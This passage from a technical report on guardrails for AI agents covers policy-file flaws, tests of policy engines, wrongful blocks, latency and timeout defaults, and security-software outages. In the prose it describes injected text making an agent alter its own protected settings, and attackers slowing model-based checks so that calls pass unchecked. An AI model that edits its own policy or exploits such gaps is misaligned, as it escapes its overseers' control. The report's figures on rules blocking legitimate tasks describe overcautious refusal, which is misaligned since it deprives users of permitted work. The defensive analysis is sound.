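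Something similar happened in October to LiteLLM, a gateway between applications and language models. Arghire (2026) reported in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* that attackers used compromised GitHub tokens both to submit and to approve malicious packages, so the approval step gave no protection. LiteLLM is not primarily a guardrail, but a gateway handles much of the same traffic as one.

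### Who can change the policy

Reading a policy file can be risky. Early versions of Guardrails AI read their rules from XML, a general format for structured documents. GitLab's *CVE-2024-6961* (2024) reports that a policy document from an outside source could expose internal files. Two months later, GitLab's *CVE-2024-45858* (2024) described a worse flaw, in which Python code hidden in a policy file ran on the machine of whoever loaded it. Both flaws are old and have been fixed, but they show why it matters that Cedar rules, and the Starlark rules in Codex, can't change anything outside themselves.

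A damaged settings file can fail with less warning. In April 2026, Anthropic fixed a fault in which a single permission rule with certain names made Claude Code ignore the entire file, including every deny rule, without a warning. That month, Anthropic also added a warning to its extension for the VS Code editor for when the program couldn't read users' settings and wasn't applying their rules. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.162 to v2.1.165 Major Updates* (2026) lists a June fix for cases in which Claude Code didn't apply rules set by an organisation.

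An organisation can now require Claude Code to fetch its current rules at startup and to exit if it can't. This prevents Claude Code from starting without them, but work stops whenever the rules are unavailable.

Coding agents face a further problem because a software project can contain its own rules. A developer who downloads a stranger's project may also download permissions that the stranger wrote. Codex therefore loads a project's rules only if the user has trusted the project. Claude Code applies a project's deny rules and prompt rules immediately, since they can only restrict the agent, but applies allow rules only after the user accepts a dialog that lists them.

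Claude Code also has a local settings file for the user's private rules, and this file normally needs no such approval. But a project can include a file with the same name, so Claude Code uses Git, the version control program, to check whether the file belongs to the project. It runs Git only after the user has trusted the folder. Until then, it generally treats the file as the project's.

An agent that can edit files might also change its own policy. OSV's *CVE-2026-25722* (2026) records a flaw in the protection of sensitive folders, including the one that holds a project's Claude Code settings. An attacker who got the agent to read their text could make it create or change files in those folders without the user's confirmation. Anthropic had fixed the flaw by February 2026. In October, it made Claude's file tools require confirmation before editing the local copy of an organisation's rules,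 and made the program reject a stored copy that fails verification.

Users change policies as they work, often without opening the policy file. When someone adds a command to the allow list in Codex, the program writes a rule that also applies to future sessions. Codex can also propose such a rule when it asks for permission, and OpenAI tells users to review the suggestion carefully. Claude Code offers to remember an approval only when the prompt can show everything the new rule would allow. If the user approves a line with several commands, Claude Code saves a separate rule for each command that needed approval, so the permission doesn't depend on the exact combination.

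Add-ons can override the rules. According to Anthropic's documentation, a "mod", which is an extension the user installs, can approve a call that a deny rule refuses if the user has neither organisation-managed settings nor a Team or Enterprise login. In that set-up, installing a mod can change the policy as much as deleting a rule would. If an organisation manages the settings, the refusal stands by default.

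### Testing the engine against a model

Cedar's developers check their production engine, written in the fast language Rust, against the formal model described earlier. The model is simpler and easier to reason about, but the proofs about it don't automatically hold for the engine. The developers therefore give both programs the same randomly generated cases:

```
repeat many times:
    generate a policy, a request and the data they refer to
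    compare the model's decision with the production engine's
    if they differ, report the case
```

Suppose the production engine miscounted days in leap years. The generator might eventually produce an order that is 91 days old but that the engine counts as 90. Under the shop's 90-day rule, the model would return "deny" and the engine "allow". A developer would then investigate, even if nobody had thought to test leap years.

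A useful test case needs a request that fits the policy closely enough to reach its conditions. If the generator chose the policy and the request independently at random, most requests would name an action that no rule mentioned. Both programs would then return "deny" by default, and the test would show almost nothing about how they evaluate rules.

Shaw compares Oathpost's two engines in the same way, but neither engine has proved properties, and the two share some code. Cedar's model is a stronger reference because it is a separate program with proved properties. The comparison still can't reveal a flaw in a decision that both programs make by design. For example, Cedar skips a `forbid` rule that causes an error. If the model does the same, the shop's refund without an order date produces no mismatch.

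The comparison also starts from an already assembled request, so it would not reveal that a path led to another file, that a shell would rewrite a command or that a gateway did not enforce the engine's decision. Shaw's generated requests covered some of the code around the engines because they also passed through Oathpost's interception points.

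## Guardrails that block or delay legitimate work

A guardrail can harm the shop even if it blocks every bad refund. It may refuse legitimate refunds, take so long to approve them that customers give up, or stop the whole service if it breaks. All three failures reduce what engineers call availability, which means that a system does its work when people need it. Teams can test for availability just as they test for wrongful allows, but a change that improves one result often worsens the other.

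### What strict rules cost

Researchers usually measure wrongful blocks by benign utility, the agent's success rate without attacks. Yu and colleagues measured it in all four AgentDojo environments, with and without the NOMOS rules.

| Environment | Tasks | Without rules | With rules | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 20 | 75.0% | 70.0% | −5.0 (−20.0 to +10.0) |
| Banking | 16 | 79.2% | 70.8% | −8.3 (−20.8 to +2.1) |
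| Office | 40 | 87.5% | 65.0% | −22.5 (−37.5 to −7.5) |
| Messaging | 21 | 90.5% | 14.3% | −76.2 (−90.5 to −57.1) |

The travel and banking intervals include zero, so those losses could be due to chance. The other two losses are too large to be due to chance. In messaging, the agent completed 19 of the 21 tasks without the rules and 3 with them, and a second run with the rules gave the same result. These rules include the repair described earlier, which stopped the remaining attacks but made the loss much larger.

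Yu and colleagues attribute nearly all of the interference with legitimate work to the cause already described for messaging. The rule allows only targets that the user named, but the agent often has to find the target by reading. For example, if a user asks for a summary of an article that Bob posted, the link is in Bob's message and not in the request, so the rule blocks it. The rule rarely interferes with banking tasks, because most of them involve paying someone the user named or has paid before.

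They argue that no adjustment to this rule would stop it from blocking legitimate work, because the rule cannot distinguish a harmless target the agent discovered from a planted one. A different rule might also accept people and channels in the workspace's own records, but they did not test whether that would let attacks succeed again. The existing rules do allow some changes. In the runs without attacks, the rules about targets allowed 29 legitimate calls across the three environments other than banking.

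The smaller losses involve only a few runs. In banking, the agent completed 38 of 48 runs without the rules and 34 with them. The rules blocked a call in only three runs. In two of these, the call was the bill payment mentioned earlier, and in the third it was a refund that the agent was about to send to the wrong account. The rest of the gap came from runs where the rules blocked nothing.

In travel, the difference is one task. The only refusal there came from the program that checks whether the user asked for a change. It looks for certain verbs, and "add" was not among them. The difference is also small partly because the travel calendar rule, described earlier, is weak. With a separately compiled set of rules that included a stricter calendar rule, the agent completed only 60% of the travel tasks.

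Two other defences also reduced the agent's completion of the same banking tasks, to 62.5% under Progent and 58.3% with a filter that removed the tools it didn't seem to need. Repeating the user's request after each call didn't measurably reduce completion (83.3%), but almost a third of attacks still succeeded. With only 16 tasks, the difference between NOMOS and Progent could be due to chance.

The choice of benchmark also affects how much guardrails appear to hinder legitimate work. In τ²-bench, breaking the airline's policy often leaves the database in the wrong state, which fails the task. Blocking calls that break the policy gives the agent a chance to do the task properly, and its success rate on airline tasks rose. On retail tasks, the rate fell from 52.4% to 50.2%, a difference well within chance.

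Mondl and colleagues warned from their field testing that people may respond to strict rules by removing them, so rules that block legitimate work can make an agent less secure. According to The Decoder, many developers found Claude Code's permission requests so disruptive that they turned off all the checks with an option called "dangerously-skip-permissions". A team that dropped the messaging rules to get its work done would return to an agent on which 70.5% of the test attacks succeeded.

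### After a refusal

How much a wrongful block disrupts work depends on what the agent can do next. Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a product for building agents, lets an organisation connect an outside security service that reviews each tool call. According to Microsoft's documentation, if the service blocks a call, the agent immediately stops and notifies the user, so one mistaken block ends the agent's work on that message.

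When a guardrail blocks an action, coding agents often find another way to continue. OpenAI published an illustrative snapshot of its own staff's use of Auto-review, in which a model reviews Codex's requests to act outside the sandbox. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and denied 7. Codex continued by a safer route after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. The snapshot doesn't show how many denials were mistakes, but even if all seven were, only three interrupted the user.

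An agent can also waste time by repeatedly attempting something the guardrail won't allow. If Claude Code's classifier keeps blocking actions, the user eventually gets a permission prompt, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. The Decoder reported that at launch this happened after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. Codex ends its current turn after too many denials. According to OpenAI, a user can also approve a recently denied action for one retry. The approval covers only that exact action, and the retry still goes through the reviewer, which can see that the user approved it.

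### How long a check takes

Every check adds its running time to the call. For fixed rules, this delay is usually negligible. NOMOS, for example, took an average of about 3 microseconds per decision over 1,801 replayed calls.

Yu and colleagues compared this with their own version of PolicyGuard, a system in which a language model reads the whole conversation before each change and decides whether the policy allows it. They tested each on the τ²-bench airline tasks in 250 conversations.

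| Check | Average time per conversation | Model calls made by the check | Average success per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.1 s | 0 | 39.2% |
| NOMOS | 21.3 s | 0 | 47.6% |
| Model-based verifier | 37.1 s | 347 | 47.2% |

With the verifier, which called a model once for every change the agent attempted, conversations took 74% longer on average than with NOMOS. The 95th percentile, a measure of the slowest conversations, was 2.8 times as high. If the checks account for the whole difference in the averages, each one took about 11 seconds. Conversations with NOMOS took about a second longer than those without a check. NOMOS makes its decisions in microseconds, so they can't explain the extra second, but the agent may have spent it responding to refusals.

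The extra time brought no clear improvement in task success. The verifier's performance also depended heavily on the model it used. With a model running on the team's own hardware, the agent completed only 16% of tasks in all five trials, compared with 32% under NOMOS. These figures come from NOMOS's developers, who wrote the version of PolicyGuard they tested, so the original may be faster. A model can also judge requirements that fixed rules can't express, a benefit that task success may not reflect.

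In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that attackers can also cause delays deliberately by making model-based guardrails reason for far longer, with latency up to 148 times the normal level. An agent that has to wait for each decision can do no useful work in the meantime, even if the guardrail eventually gives the right answer.

### When no decision arrives

A time limit prevents an endless wait, but the system then needs a rule for when it expires. Zhou and colleagues point out that a strict limit only changes the type of failure. An attacker who can slow the check down can get a call through unchecked if the system fails open, or stop legitimate work if it fails closed.

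Published systems make different choices.

| System | What goes wrong | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot Studio's outside security check | No decision within one second, or an error | allow |
| Codex's automatic reviewer | The review times out | refuse |
| Mondl and colleagues' Cedar system | The policy engine or the program around it has an error | refuse |
| Hooks in Anthropic's agent software | The hook's code fails | allow |
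| Strands Agents with Cedar | The framework can't identify the user | refuse |

Mondl and colleagues describe their choice as "prioritizing safety over availability". For Copilot Studio, Microsoft emphasises a smooth user experience, and if the outside service doesn't answer in time, the agent "assumes approval and continues". The agent still has some protection in that case, because the service supplements Copilot Studio's own defences against prompt injection.

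One second is very little time for a language model to reason about a tool call. A service as slow as the verifier in Yu and colleagues' test would miss the one-second deadline almost every time, and under the default setting the service would then block almost nothing. Only a test of the whole system with the deadline enforced would reveal this.

Administrators can change the default so that a missing answer blocks the request. However, a note on the same documentation page says the tool will run if no decision arrives within a second, and doesn't mention this setting. The note may only describe the default, but an organisation that relies on blocking has reason to test the setting. Microsoft still labels the feature a preview that isn't meant for production.

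*Guardian Review IDs, Timeouts and Delta Transcripts* (Vaughan, 2026) describes the opposite default in Codex, which denies an action if its review times out. OpenAI reports timeouts separately from other denials, and Codex tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove an action unsafe. Without that information, the agent might abandon a legitimate approach because the reviewer was slow. The separate label also helps anyone counting wrongful blocks, because slow reviewers and mistaken ones need different fixes.

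Failing open is easiest to justify when faults are accidental and brief, because a harmful call would get through only if it happened during one. It is much harder to justify when an attacker can cause the fault, because the attacker can then send a harmful call while the check is down. Failing closed avoids this risk, but it makes every tool depend on the guardrail. If the shop's policy engine goes down for an hour, the agent can't pay refunds or even look up orders.

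### Outages in other protective software

Companies that protect websites and computers have long dealt with the same problem. In each of the following three outages, a company changed part of its security software, and the change stopped the systems that the software protected. None of the outages involved AI agents, and all three accounts come from the companies themselves.

#### Cloudflare, July 2019

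Cloudflare's servers sit between websites and their visitors. Its web application firewall checks each request against a set of rules and blocks those that look like attacks. On 2 July 2019, an engineer released a small change to the rules against one type of attack. The new rule contained a badly written text pattern, which made the matching program try a huge number of ways of dividing up the text (Graham-Cumming, 2019, *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019*). With a simplified version of the pattern, matching a text of three characters takes 23 steps, and matching one of 22 characters takes 555.

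The rule used up the processing capacity that handled web traffic across Cloudflare's network. For 27 minutes, visitors to sites behind Cloudflare got error pages, and at one point the company had lost 80% of its traffic.

Cloudflare had released the rule in "simulate" mode, its equivalent of log-only mode, so the rule wasn't supposed to affect visitors. But a rule has to run before anyone can log its result. Trial policies in AgentCore have to run too, though Cedar's design makes a runaway rule less likely there.

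Before the release, Cloudflare's test suite sent the firewall many requests to check that it blocked attacks and let ordinary traffic through. The suite didn't measure processor use, and the new rule didn't make it take longer to run. A safeguard against excessive processor use would have helped, but Cloudflare had removed it by mistake weeks earlier while trying to make the firewall more efficient.

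Cloudflare released its ordinary software in stages, first to employees, then to some customers, then to everyone. Firewall rules skipped these stages so that the company could respond quickly to new attacks. This rule wasn't urgent, but it still reached the whole network in seconds.

Afterwards, Cloudflare restored the safeguard and inspected all 3,868 of its managed firewall rules by hand. It set dates for adding performance measurements to the test suite and for adopting a matching program with guaranteed limits on running time. It also decided to release rules in stages, except in emergencies.

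#### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor looks for attacks on the computer where it is installed. On Windows, part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike updates the sensor's detection rules separately from its code. On 19 July 2024, one of these updates caused "a widespread outage" (CrowdStrike, *Channel File 291 Incident*, 2024). Ten days later, about 99% of Windows sensors were back online.

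CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a type of rule that was defined with 21 input fields, although the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. Earlier rules accepted anything in field 21, so the sensor never had to read it, and several updates caused no problems. A new rule on 19 July required a particular value in that field. When the sensor tried to read it, it went past the end of the list in memory and crashed the computer.

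CrowdStrike's tests could have found the miscount before release if one of them had tried a specific value in field 21. NOMOS checks for a similar mistake, argument mismatches.

| Gap that CrowdStrike found | What it added |
|---|---|
| Nothing compared the number of fields in the definition with the number the code supplied | A comparison when CrowdStrike builds the sensor |
| The sensor didn't check whether it was reading past the end of the list | A check while the sensor runs |
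| All 12 automated test cases accepted anything in field 21 | Tests that use a specific value in each field |
| The program that validated updates assumed the sensor supplied 21 values | A check that rules don't use more fields than the sensor supplies |
| CrowdStrike tested an initial rule of each type in the sensor, but not every later one | A test of every new rule before release |
| Updates didn't go out in stages | Staged releases, and more control for customers over when they receive updates |

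The validator's mistake shows why a static check needs accurate information about the live system. The new rule matched the definition the validator compared it with, but that definition was wrong about the sensor.

#### Cloudflare, December 2025

On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare was trying to protect customers from a serious flaw in React, a widely used framework for building websites. According to Cloudflare (2025), its firewall needed to examine larger requests, so engineers began raising the size limit in stages. An internal tool for testing new firewall rules couldn't handle the larger size, and nobody needed it at that moment, so the engineers switched it off.

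They did this through a system that sent settings to every server within seconds. On Cloudflare's older servers, the switch correctly skipped the test rules, but later code required a result from them and failed without one. Affected websites, which accounted for about 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare handled, returned errors for about 25 minutes.

Cloudflare had used this emergency switch many times, and the engineers followed its written procedure. But they had never used it on a rule whose action was to run another set of rules. The bug had been in the code for years, and no test had covered that combination. The newer version of the software, written in Rust, didn't have the bug. Turning a rule off may therefore need its own test, even if the rule works correctly while it is on.

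Cloudflare had decided in 2019 to release firewall rules in stages, but this change was to a setting, and settings still reached the whole network at once. Another settings change had caused a longer outage on 18 November 2025. Cloudflare had started work on safer releases after that outage but hadn't finished when the second one happened. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), published two weeks after the second outage, set out a plan to treat settings as cautiously as software and to test how every system that handles traffic behaves when something fails.

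In spring 2026, Cloudflare reported that it had completed the plan. A new system called Snapstone releases settings gradually, monitors their effects and reverses them automatically if problems appear. Cloudflare also wrote programming rules based on the two outages, and AI reviewers check all new code against those rules.

Cloudflare's own security slowed its response to outages in 2019 and 2025. In 2019, engineers couldn't log in to the internal control panel because the login service was down. In 2025, access controls again kept staff from the tools they needed. Cloudflare has since built backup ways into 18 important services, and more than 200 employees practised using them in April 2026.

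Cloudflare also changed its systems to keep using the last working configuration when they can't read a new one, which it calls "fail stale". If that isn't possible, they fail open or closed depending on whether reduced service is better than none. Cloudflare chose to have its bot detection fail open, because it would rather let some bots through than take its customers' websites offline. An agent's policy engine could also fall back on its last working policy, which would keep most rules in force without stopping the agent. But if the shop had just added an urgent prohibition, the older policy wouldn't contain it.
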